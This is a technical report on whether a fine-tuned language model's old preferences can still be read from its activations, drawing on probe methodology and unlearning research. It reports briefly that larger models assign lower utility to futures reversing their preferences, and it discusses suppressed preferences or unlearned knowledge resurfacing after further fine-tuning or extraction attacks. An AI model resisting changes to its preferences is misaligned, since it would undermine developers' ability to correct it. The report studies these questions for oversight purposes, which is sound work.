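# Can a language model's old preferences still be read from its activations after retraining?

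## Preferences, retraining and probes: what the question means

A large language model given the same two options repeatedly will usually pick one more often than the other. Researchers call such regularities the model's preferences, without settling whether anything in the model resembles wanting. Developers can change these preferences, and so the model's answers, by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone what happened inside the model. But as a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often use these to predict which option it will choose. This report is about whether they can still predict the earlier preferences from the retrained model's activations, and what success would mean.

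There is little direct evidence, so much of the argument relies on unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. That knowledge often remains readable inside the model afterwards. Here, the original model is the model before the fine-tuning meant to change its preferences, and the edited model is the same model after it. The old preferences are those that show in the original model's choices, and the new preferences are those that show in the edited model's choices.

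### How researchers measure a preference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "You receive a horse" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, they asked about each pair twenty times, ten in each order.

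The order of the options can change which one a model chooses. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as how the model expresses indifference when the prompt forbids a tie. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a fifty-fifty split, and across many models this averaging made the choices much easier to fit.

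What they fit is a utility for each option, a number chosen so that differences between numbers predict which option the model picks. Their version, a Thurstonian model, treats the utility of an option as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, turns a difference into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Take some invented numbers. The kayak has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, the horse mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6), about 0.73, or fourteen to fifteen choices in twenty. Real fitting runs in the opposite direction. The researcher has the counts, and an algorithm looks for the means and variances that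 best reproduce them. For 500 outcomes Mazeika and colleagues needed 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible ones.

Predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every mean, or multiply all means and standard deviations by the same positive factor. Utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit. If a kayak's utility falls from 1.0 to 0.2 after fine-tuning, that change means nothing by itself, because only comparisons between options are meaningful across the original and edited models.

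A fit of this kind can also fail, so a good fit is somewhat informative. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. One weakness, which matters particularly for retraining, is that the prompts do not specify a background state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure. Fine-tuning that changed a model's assumptions about the world would therefore also shift its utilities, and in the choice data this would look the same as a change in preference.

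### Changing the preferences on purpose

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to rewrite a model's utilities, which they call utility control. Their target was the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, a body of citizens chosen by lot. They drew profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and assigned each profile to one of the two main parties at random. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then voted as that person. Six simulated citizens voted on each question, and the share voting for an option became the target probability p, so a five-to-one vote gave the majority option a target of about 0.83.

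They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 such questions about 373 outcomes. The training minimised the sum of two terms. One was

−p log P(o₁) − (1 − p) log P(o₂)

where P(o₁) and P(o₂) are the model's probabilities of answering with each option. It is smallest when the model chooses the first option exactly as often as the assembly did. The other term penalised any drift of the model's activations, at every layer, away from those of the original model on ordinary instruction-following text. Its purpose was to keep the model's general abilities intact.

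On 2,550 further questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The edited model's utilities over a separate set of US policy proposals also showed visibly less political bias, so the change extended beyond the training questions. The 2,550 questions are a weaker test of this because they pair outcomes from the same pool as the training questions.

The original model agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of questions, so it disagreed on about 27 in 100, while the edited model disagreed on about 9. On two-way choices, this means that between 17 and 36 answers in 100 changed sides and that the old and new preferences coincide on at least 64. Someone who could read only the new preferences from the edited model would therefore still get most of the old ones right, so the informative cases are the pairs whose order flipped.

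Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions and counted how often the model named the option with the highest utility. The share fell from 36.6% before the edit to 30.0% after it, which they take as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. That may be right, but they do not report whether the remaining answers followed the old utilities instead. Checking this would have been an easy first step toward answering the question.

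### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a vector of numbers for each token, adjusts it using information from earlier tokens, and passes it on. These vectors are the model's activations. In current models, each vector contains thousands of numbers, very few of which individually have a meaning a person could name.

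A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some label, here a utility. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) write it as μ̂ = w·x + b, where x is the activations, w is the weights and b is a constant. If a layer produced only the three numbers 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 with a constant of −0.1, the probe would predict 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the prediction grows as an activation vector moves along it. The researcher fits the weights on some options and tests them on others.

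When a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model does not necessarily use that information when it chooses. For example, a model may compute many things about a kayak that do not affect its answer.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted linear probes to utilities, but only in models they had not edited. The probes stayed near chance in the smallest models. In larger ones, their accuracy approached that of the utilities fitted directly to choices, and the researchers concluded that such models represent utility internally. They report no probe of the model they retrained on the citizen assembly's votes, so they showed that its choices changed but did not test what happened to the old ranking in its activations. If a probe did find the old ranking there, part of the reason could be the penalty on drifting activations, which pulls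 the edited model back towards the original. Fine-tuning without that penalty might preserve less.

### What may have become of the old preferences

Suppose a developer takes the model that ranked the kayak over the horse and trains it to choose the horse. The edited model's utilities are 0.2 for the kayak and 1.0 for the horse, with the same standard deviations as before, so it picks the kayak with probability Φ(−0.8), about 0.21. Its choices no longer show the kayak's former lead of 0.6, but several different changes inside the model could have produced this result.

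The old ranking may simply be gone, with nothing in the activations reflecting that the kayak ever came out ahead.

The old preference may also be present but blocked. In that case, the middle layers would still compute an evaluation that ranks the kayak first, but some adjustment closer to the output would keep that evaluation from determining the answer.

The developer's training may instead have kept the mechanism and changed what it represents, so that the horse now scores highest along the direction where the kayak used to. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues found that when they changed a model's preferences by prompting, readings along a single direction shifted with the preferences, though this doesn't show whether retraining has the same effect.

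Finally, the old ranking may be inferable from the text of the options alone. To process "You receive a kayak", the edited model has to represent that a kayak is a boat, that people use it for leisure, and roughly what it costs. If the original model's preferences followed properties like these, a probe fitted with the old utilities as labels can rebuild the old ranking from those properties alone. A person who had never seen the model could guess that it ranked $500,000 above $10 and both above the asteroid.

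From here on, suppression means that the old preferences remain in a form that could drive choices again but are kept from doing so. The blocked ranking is a clear example. Replacement means that the old preferences no longer exist in such a form, either because the ranking has disappeared or because the direction that encoded it now encodes the new ranking. In both cases, the old preferences may still be inferable from the text, which is the main reason that reading them from the activations does not show whether they were suppressed or replaced. Training could also do both in the same model, for example by replacing its ranking of kayaks and horses but only suppressing its ranking of political outcomes.

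The difference matters to developers because a suppressed preference might reappear. This could happen in situations unlike the training questions, such as when the model chooses which task to carry out instead of answering "A" or "B". It could also happen after further training unrelated to preferences, if that training disturbs whatever blocks the old preference. If the preference has been replaced, the model could still acquire it again, but only by learning it afresh. A developer who makes the opposite mistake, taking text-based guesswork for a suppressed preference, will keep retraining a model that has no old preference left to remove.

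The issue may grow as models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assign lower utility to futures that reverse their strong preferences. They add that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes. An answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence about what training does to activations.

### Traces of the edit are something else

Fine-tuning can leave its own traces in a model's activations, and these are easy to confuse with remnants of what was there before. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow theme. They ran each model and the version from before fine-tuning on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then averaged the differences between their activations. The resulting vector often revealed the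 theme. For a model whose training on number sequences had made it favour cats, the words associated with the vector included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An automated investigator given these vectors and allowed five prompts identified the broad theme for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

The traces depend on how narrow the training is. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten on the theme weakened them considerably, and the broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or none. The citizen-assembly edit falls between these cases. It was narrow in that its questions all had one format, but its penalty on drifting activations discouraged the kind of shift on unrelated text that Minder and colleagues measured.

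Such a trace carries information about what the developer trained the model towards. In the kayak example it might point to horses. It need not carry anything about the old ranking, and a little algebra shows when it can be ignored. If the edit adds the same vector δ to the activations of every option, a probe's prediction becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

and every option's reading moves by the same amount, w·δ. The order of the options stays as it was. A constant trace can neither reveal the old ranking nor hide it.

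A trace that differs from option to option is a bigger problem. Suppose the edited model's activations reflect both the new utilities and how much training changed each option's utility, with the kayak lowered by 0.8 and the horse raised by 0.6. A probe could then reverse those changes, computing 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 for the kayak and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the horse. This would recover the old utilities even though no old ranking survives in the model. Whether real edited models carry such a record for each option is unknown, and the averages that Minder and colleagues took over unrelated web text could not have detected one.

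## How to test whether old preferences are still readable

The test needs the original model, the edited model and a single list of options. Researchers measure the old and new utilities by asking both models about the same pairs of options in the same words. They then run each option alone through both models and store the activations from the same layer and token. They fit a linear probe on some of the options, using the old utilities as labels. They then correlate the probe's readings from the edited model with the old utilities on the remaining options. Correlation suits utilities because it ignores shifts and rescaling. It is 1 when the readings and utilities lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

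### Setting up the comparison

Researchers should first check that the preference edit changed the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests keep working after a model undergoes further training. It left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely moved. The cosine between old and new activations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was at least 0.9998. A probe could hardly fail on a layer that close to the original, so its success would show only that the training acted somewhere else. The model's choices must also have changed on the options used in the test, because no analysis can separate old and new utilities that are nearly identical.

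Matching the layer matters because models encode utility along different directions at different layers. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that probes from early layers were nearly perpendicular to probes from late ones, and that early probes predicted poorly on late activations. From about layer 26 onwards, the directions agreed well. The choice of token also makes some difference. On Gemma, readings at the end of the user's message worked better than an average over the words of the task. If researchers read the two models at different layers or tokens, or under different prompts, a probe may fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

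Researchers should also choose the layer without looking at the test options. Mazeika and colleagues report the highest test accuracy across layers for each model, which probably overstates their probes' accuracy a little, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

### Why the test options must be new

A linear probe's perfect fit on the training options is no evidence that the activations contain the old preferences. Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a linear probe on that model has 4,097 adjustable values (a weight for each number, plus a constant). The outcome set of Mazeika and colleagues has 500 options, which give the probe 500 equations to satisfy. Unless some activation vectors are exact combinations of others, the probe can satisfy all 500, even if the researchers replace every utility with a random number.

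Fitting the probe on more options helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Gilg and colleagues fitted their Gemma probe on 4,000 tasks, still fewer than the 5,376 numbers in each activation vector. To limit overfitting, they penalised large weights, set the strength of the penalty using another 1,000 tasks, and tested the probe on a further 1,000. They took the test utilities from a separate round of choices, so that fitting errors in the first round would not raise the probe's test score. On new tasks, the probe's readings correlated 0.867 with the utilities in Gemma and 0.943 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

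Researchers have to split the outcomes, not just the questions, between training and test sets. In the citizen-assembly experiment, each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so almost every outcome in a random fifth of the questions will also appear in the rest. A probe fitted on such a split could memorise a number for an outcome such as the kayak and reuse it in the test.

New options can be too similar to the training options to test a probe well. If "You receive $10,000" is in the training set, "You receive $500,000" is only partly new. Gilg and colleagues therefore also held out whole topics, and the correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872. In another experiment on Gemma, they removed the probe's direction from the activations, fitted a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Predictions on familiar topics stayed almost as accurate throughout, but predictions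 on unfamiliar topics collapsed after the first removal. They conclude that the later directions encoded peculiarities of the topics. A probe trained to find old preferences in an edited model could easily pick up directions like these, so I would give more weight to a test on unfamiliar topics.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can fit the probe on either model. For a frozen probe, they fit it on the original model's activations, with the old utilities as labels, then apply it to the edited model without changing its weights, its constant or any rescaling of the inputs. For a refitted probe, they use the edited model's activations and the same labels. They need to test both probes on options that were not used for fitting. A frozen probe that had memorised its training options would still predict their old utilities in the edited model if the activations had not moved far.

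Researchers use a frozen probe to test whether the old direction still encodes the old ranking. The probe can fail even when the ranking is intact. Suppose a model has only two activations. The original model represents the kayak as (1.0, 0) and the horse as (0.4, 0), and the probe's weights are (1, 0). The edited model represents them as (0, 1.0) and (0, 0.4). The frozen probe now gives 0 for both, though the kayak still leads by 0.6 in the second activation. A refitted probe with weights (0, 1) recovers that lead.

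Smaller rotations do less damage. If two classes form equally round clouds of points, a probe at an angle θ to the direction that now separates them keeps a share cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30°, half at 60° and nothing at 90°. Tsatsos measured such rotations in four model families. One successor in each family was fine-tuned on reasoning texts written by a stronger model, and another was the developer's chat version. The direction from safe to unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, changed by just −0.011 to +0.027 from starting values of 0.878 to 0.931. Under the cosine rule, the frozen probe should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available to a refitted one in the models trained on reasoning texts. It kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was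 in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

This is encouraging for frozen probes in general, but nobody had trained those successors to reverse which requests count as harmful. A preference edit targets what the probe reads, so the rotation could be much larger.

Gilg and colleagues came close to the required test when they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic character and applied the original model's preference probe to it. The probe's readings had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. The test requires their correlation with the original model's utilities, which Gilg and colleagues do not report. They also took readings from the fine-tuned model under a prompt describing the sadist, but used no such prompt for the original, so the contexts did not match.

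A probe refitted to the edited model can recover the old ranking even if retraining has rotated the direction that encoded it. But a good score shows only that the ranking can be recovered somehow. If the refitted probe scores well and the frozen one scores poorly, the old ranking may have moved to another direction, or the refitted probe may have rebuilt it from the content of the options.

### When old and new preferences overlap

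Suppose that on new options a probe's readings from the edited model correlate 0.60 with the old utilities. That looks like a surviving preference. But the readings also correlate 0.70 with the new utilities, and the old and new utilities correlate 0.50 with each other. (All these numbers are invented.) A probe that read only the new utilities, plus some unrelated noise, would still correlate with the old ones at

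0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

so more than half of the 0.60 could come from overlap.

A partial correlation removes that part. Write s for the probe's score, o for the old utilities and n for the new ones, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The best straight-line prediction of s from n is 0.70n, and that of o from n is 0.50n. Subtract these predictions and correlate what remains, s − 0.70n with o − 0.50n. The remainders have covariance 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 and variances 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In general,

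r(s,o | n) = (r(s,o) − r(s,n) · r(o,n)) / √((1 − r(s,n)²)(1 − r(o,n)²))

which here is 0.25 / √(0.51 × 0.75), or about 0.40. So the probe does predict something about the old preferences that the new ones do not explain.

The text of the options may explain it. A text-only baseline is a second predictor of the old utilities, fitted on the same training options but given only their words, either as word counts or as the output of a separate text encoder. Call its prediction t. Suppose it correlates 0.60 with the probe's score, 0.60 with the old utilities and 0.50 with the new ones. To remove both n and t, researchers apply the formula again to correlations that already exclude n:

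r(s,o | n,t) = (r(s,o | n) − r(s,t | n) · r(o,t | n)) / √((1 − r(s,t | n)²)(1 − r(o,t | n)²))

With r(s,o | n) and r(s,t | n) both 0.404 and r(o,t | n) equal to 0.467, the result is about 0.27. This is a reasonable measure of how decodable the old preferences still are. With 1,000 independent test options, chance would move it by about 0.03 either way, and with 100 options by about 0.1. Options on the same topic aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

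Choices are noisy, so the measured new utilities are an imperfect copy of the real ones, and correcting for them removes only part of the overlap. If a fifth of the variance in the measured new utilities is noise unrelated to anything else, the real overlap accounts for 0.35 / 0.8, or about 0.44, of the original 0.60 correlation, rather than 0.35. The partial correlation given the new utilities would then be about 0.31 instead of 0.40. Researchers can estimate the noise by measuring the new utilities twice and correlating the results.

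A weak text-only baseline has a similar effect, since any content it misses will look like a surviving preference. A strong baseline may remove too much, because, as Gilg and colleagues point out, an encoder fitted to predict utilities may pick up some evaluation along with description. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting preferences that the text does not reveal. Even a perfect correction would leave one ambiguity, because the partial correlation would also rise if the activations contained a record of how far the edit moved each option.

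Gilg and colleagues used partial correlations on real preferences, though they created personas with prompts instead of retraining. They fitted a probe under one persona, applied it under another, and checked whose utilities its predictions resembled. Across 30 such pairs, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.375 with the default assistant's utilities, which fell to 0.293 after controlling for the active persona's utilities. The same control barely changed the correlation with the utilities of the persona used to fit the probe, from 0.674 to 0.672.

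The second result is a reason for caution about frozen probes. No persona in that experiment was an earlier state of another, so the 0.672 cannot reflect preferences left over from before retraining. The probe's weights probably reproduced much of the old ranking from content that the activations carry under every persona. If so, a frozen probe needs the text-only baseline as much as a refitted one does.

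A simpler check uses only pairs whose order flipped, such as one where the original model preferred the kayak and the edited model prefers the horse. Researchers can count how often the probe still ranks the original model's choice first. A result well above half is easy to interpret. But a probe whose ranking mixes the old and new ones, with more weight on the new, will score below half even though it carries some information about the old ranking, so the partial correlation is more sensitive.

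### Control labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the related problem that a probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, so every occurrence of "dog" had the same arbitrary label. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

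A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, although the network could have memorised almost any labelling.

Their control works because most test words also occur in the training text. In a preference test, however, every test option is new. If researchers give each option its own random utility, memorising the training options won't help the probe, and its test correlation should be near zero. A clearly positive correlation means that something has leaked between the training and test sets, perhaps through near-duplicates. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a check of this type on several formal tasks. On one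 of them, parity, probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, against a baseline of 50%, while the real probes were at or very near 100%.

Researchers could adapt the original control by assigning the random numbers to a recurring feature of the options, such as their topic. For example, every option about boats might get 0.7 and every option about animals −0.2. A probe that predicts these numbers on new options has read the topic from the activations. The researchers would then have to work out how much of the old ranking the topic alone could account for.

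Researchers should run random-label controls on both the original and the retrained model. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first on real tags, 96.6% against 97.2%, but higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0. Word identity was apparently harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Fine-tuning may likewise change how easily a probe can memorise labels without changing any preference.

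### When a linear probe finds nothing

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations, so it can miss information that they contain. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and the old utility is high when their signs match and low when they differ. The probe's outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to twice its constant term, and so do its outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No choice of weights can therefore place both high-utility options above both low-utility ones. The product of the two activations separates them, because it is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ.

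Linear probes can miss information, so the usual response is to try a small neural network as well. Nonlinear decoders have sometimes recovered supposedly removed knowledge that linear probes missed. Controls matter more with a network because it can fit random labels more easily. When Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which word each word depends on grammatically, a network scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%. On a random version of the task, the network scored 93.0% and the simpler probe 82.4%. In one group of models in *Refit the Probe*, a network recovered no more than the linear probe and generally did slightly worse, which makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed something.

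The probe can also fail for less interesting reasons, such as too few options, noisy utilities, or information spread over several layers. Researchers can rule out some of these by checking that the same procedure, with the same number of options, recovers the old utilities from the original model and the new utilities from the edited one. If both checks succeed and the refitted probe still finds nothing beyond the new utilities and the text, the old ranking is probably not linearly readable at that layer and token. It could still be present elsewhere in the model, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

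## The case that readable preferences were only suppressed

When developers fine-tune a model on choices, the training corrects its answers and changes little once they are right. It doesn't specifically target the steps that produced the old answers. If a small adjustment near the output is enough to make the model choose the horse over the kayak, the evaluation that favoured the kayak can survive. When a probe then reads the old ranking from the fine-tuned model, supporters of the suppression view conclude that training suppressed the ranking without removing it.

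The main support for this view comes from unlearning, where researchers have repeatedly found traces of the removed material in a model's activations. Other papers, including *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a little further fine-tuning brings the old behaviour back.

These results are about knowledge, such as facts about invented authors or out-of-date programming commands, so applying them to preferences is an inference. The basis for it is that the training is similar, since in both cases a developer adjusts a model's weights until its outputs change. But many unlearning methods only train a model not to give an answer, whereas a preference edit gives it a new ranking of the same options, which it has to compute somewhere.

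### Information shared by the original and unlearned models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared models before and after unlearning on two benchmarks. TOFU contains profiles of 200 invented authors, some of which the model has to forget, and MUSE uses BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict whether a question belonged to the forget set, the material chosen for removal. The probes could still identify held-out forget-set questions after every major unlearning method tested on a Llama model, even where the usual output-based measure suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

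Whether a question belongs to the forget set is much less information than the knowledge the model was trained to forget. A probe may correctly classify a question about an author's best-known book as part of the forget set without recovering the book's title from the model's activations.

Goel and colleagues measured what remained with mutual information, I(Y;Z), which is the number of bits by which seeing the activations Z reduces uncertainty about a label Y. Here, Y is whether a question is in the forget set. If half the questions are, the initial uncertainty H(Y) is 1 bit, so I(Y;Z) lies between 0 and 1.

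An accurate probe implies that this information is present, but the inequality that Goel and colleagues print to show it, a version of Fano's inequality, is empty in this case. It reads

P(error) ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2) / log 2

and for a two-way label H(Y) is at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Every probe satisfies it, whatever the activations contain. The version for two-way labels does the job:

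H_b(e) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y;Z), where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and e is the probe's error rate. If a probe errs on 10% of questions from a balanced set, H_b(0.1) is 0.47, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about membership.

This still leaves open whether the unlearned model carries the same information as the original. Write B for the original model's activations on a question and U for the unlearned model's. Goel and colleagues split the information in each:

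I(Y;B) = information unique to B + shared information

I(Y;U) = information unique to U + shared information

They call the part unique to B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they fit one probe on B and another on U, both at the final layer, and penalise the probes for giving different predictions on the same question. The estimate is H(Y) minus the average loss of the two probes.

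Two of their examples show why agreement matters. For a question about the writing style of an invented author called Xin Lee Williams, a probe on the original model gave a 92% chance of forget-set membership and a probe on the unlearned model gave 85%, so the probes can be made to agree with little loss of accuracy. For a question about a book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the probabilities were 95% and 17%, so a shared prediction must be less accurate for at least one model. The probes can have different weights, so a rotation like the one Tsatsos measured would not lower the score by itself.

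On TOFU, the Llama model gave these results, in bits:

| Unlearning method | Unique to the original model | Shared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the forget set | – | 0.002 | – |

Gradient ascent makes the forget-set text less likely, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the text to be kept. NPO and SimNPO train the model to treat the answers to be forgotten as rejected. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction at a chosen layer.

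If a label is balanced and errors are equally common both ways, a guess that is right 86% of the time carries about 0.41 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.08 bits at 67% and 0.002 bits at 53%. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same ordering, from 0.39 and 0.45 bits under gradient ascent to 0.07 and 0.09 under RMU. The MUSE results were almost identical.

The sums in the last column of the table should be the same for every unlearning method, because by the definition above each equals I(Y;B), which depends only on the original model. Instead, they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Perhaps the probes came out differently in each fit, since restricted probes only approximate the true quantities. Whatever the cause, the ordering of the methods is more reliable than the exact number of bits.

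Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual knowledge is associated with the risk of extraction. They attacked the unlearned models by briefly fine-tuning them on harmless examples and, separately, by removing a direction from their activations. The coefficients between residual knowledge and attack success were 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A standard test for memorised text was more weakly associated with attack success for every model and attack, with coefficients from 0.24 to 0.51. This is only indirect support for suppression, because a weak unlearning method could leave membership easier to read and knowledge easier to extract even if the attacks don't use the information the probe reads.

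Other measures of the activations are less consistently related to extraction. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations for an anonymised question from those for the same question with the names left in. In all ten models tested, averages of these differences pointed in similar directions for a subject the model knew, such as Harry Potter, but scattered for TOFU's invented authors. After unlearning, attackers who put worked examples in the prompt tended to recover less when there was more scatter, with correlations of about −0.5 across some 45 runs. But the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack, so a single measure of the activations may not show how recoverable something is.

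### Unlearning may mark what it removes

Unlearning, like other fine-tuning, may leave its own mark in the activations. After RMU, for example, activations for the forget set should stand out because the training pushed them to unusual values. A probe could then use that mark to detect membership in the forget set, even if the model retained nothing about the authors. *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues) raises the same possibility as a privacy problem, since an adversary might infer what a developer removed even when none of it is retrievable.

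The decomposition does not rule this out, even though the original model has undergone no unlearning and so has no mark for the other probe to agree with. The two probes only have to make the same predictions, and they can use different features to do so. In the usual TOFU set-up, the original model learns all 200 authors in the same way, and developers then choose which ones to remove. The original model predates that choice, so a probe on it must separate the two groups by something about the authors themselves. If a probe on the unlearned model uses the mark and gives the same answers, the shared information is high even if no knowledge of the authors has survived.

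The retrained model's score of 0.002 bits means that these probes can't infer membership from the wording of the questions. It doesn't show whether unlearning leaves a mark, because the retrained model never went through an unlearning method. A better control would run gradient ascent on the forget set in a model that had never learned those authors, then repeat the measurement. If the shared information were again near 0.41 bits, the mark alone could explain the original result, whereas a value near zero would make the case for surviving knowledge much stronger.

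The RMU results are evidence against the mark as the main explanation. RMU changes the forget set's activations more directly than the other methods do, so it should leave one of the clearest marks, but it has the lowest shared score in all three models. This evidence isn't decisive, because RMU acts at an intermediate layer and the probes read the final one.

To apply the decomposition to preferences, researchers could let Y be the option that the original model chose, using only pairs whose order the edit reversed. As a control, they would again need a model that had never held the old preferences. For knowledge, Peleg and colleagues note that the ideal control, a model trained from scratch without the subject, is usually too expensive. Preferences are harder still, because nobody knows which training text produced them. If the preferences were planted, the model before planting can serve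 as the control.

*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026), a study of code models, has a related weakness. It tested four unlearning methods on models of about seven billion parameters that had memorised commands that the makers of software libraries have since withdrawn. Linear probes could distinguish deprecated from current usage at every stage of unlearning, about as well as in the original models. A little further fine-tuning also brought the deprecated commands back, in two model families and two libraries.

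The match with the original models is striking, but a retrained model may need to represent which commands are deprecated in order to avoid writing them. For preferences, the equivalent would be a record of how the edit changed each option, from which a probe could roughly reconstruct the old ranking.

### How an output layer can ignore what it receives

Suppression is possible only if a model can carry information without expressing it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) set out to prove this for the output layer. That layer turns the last vector of activations, R, into a score for each token, V = WR + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, which stay the same if the same number is added to every score.

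Take an edited model whose last vector contains only two numbers. One of them, n, is the horse's new lead, and the other, k, is the kayak's old lead. The scores are

score of kayak = −n + 3k

score of horse = n + 3k

With n = 0.5 and k = 0.6, the kayak scores 1.3 and the horse scores 2.3, so the model picks the horse with probability 0.73. If k were −0.6, the scores would be −2.3 and −1.3, and the probability would be the same because the horse would still lead by 1. A probe can read the kayak's old lead directly from k, even though k has no effect on the choice.

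Reisizadeh and colleagues generalise this. They call a direction v ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes all the scores by the same amount, give or take ε. Let S be the sensitive content, μ_S the average position along v for that content, τ² the variance of the noise along v, Z the output token and C the text so far. Their theorem gives two bounds:

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

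N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. If μ_S follows a bell curve with variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, the activations carry at least ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits of information about the content. With ε = 0.01, the output carries at most 0.0006 bits. Changing the output layer can reduce ε to zero without removing anything from R.

The formal assumptions fit language models badly. The proof requires noise along v that is independent of the text, but a model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text. The proof also holds the text constant when bounding the output, but not when bounding the activations. The kayak example needs neither assumption, so the basic point still stands.

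The surviving argument proves only that suppression is possible. It does not imply that fine-tuning produces an insensitive direction, or that the old information lies along one. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not measure ε in the models they unlearned.

For preferences measured by two-way choices, insensitive directions are much more common than the theorem suggests. The relative odds of "A" and "B" depend only on the difference between their scores, and moving the output-layer activations perpendicular to a single vector doesn't change that difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions in which the old preferences could be stored without affecting the choice between "A" and "B". Some of these directions would change the scores of other tokens, though, so a preference that doesn't affect forced choices might still affect what the model says in its own words.

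### Decoding answers instead of labels

Reisizadeh and colleagues then tested whether real unlearned models carry forgotten content. At each layer, they trained a decoder to produce the forgotten answers as text. Each decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and was trained on 80% of the forget-set questions. The TOFU forget set had 400 questions about 20 authors, so they used 320 for training and 80 for testing.

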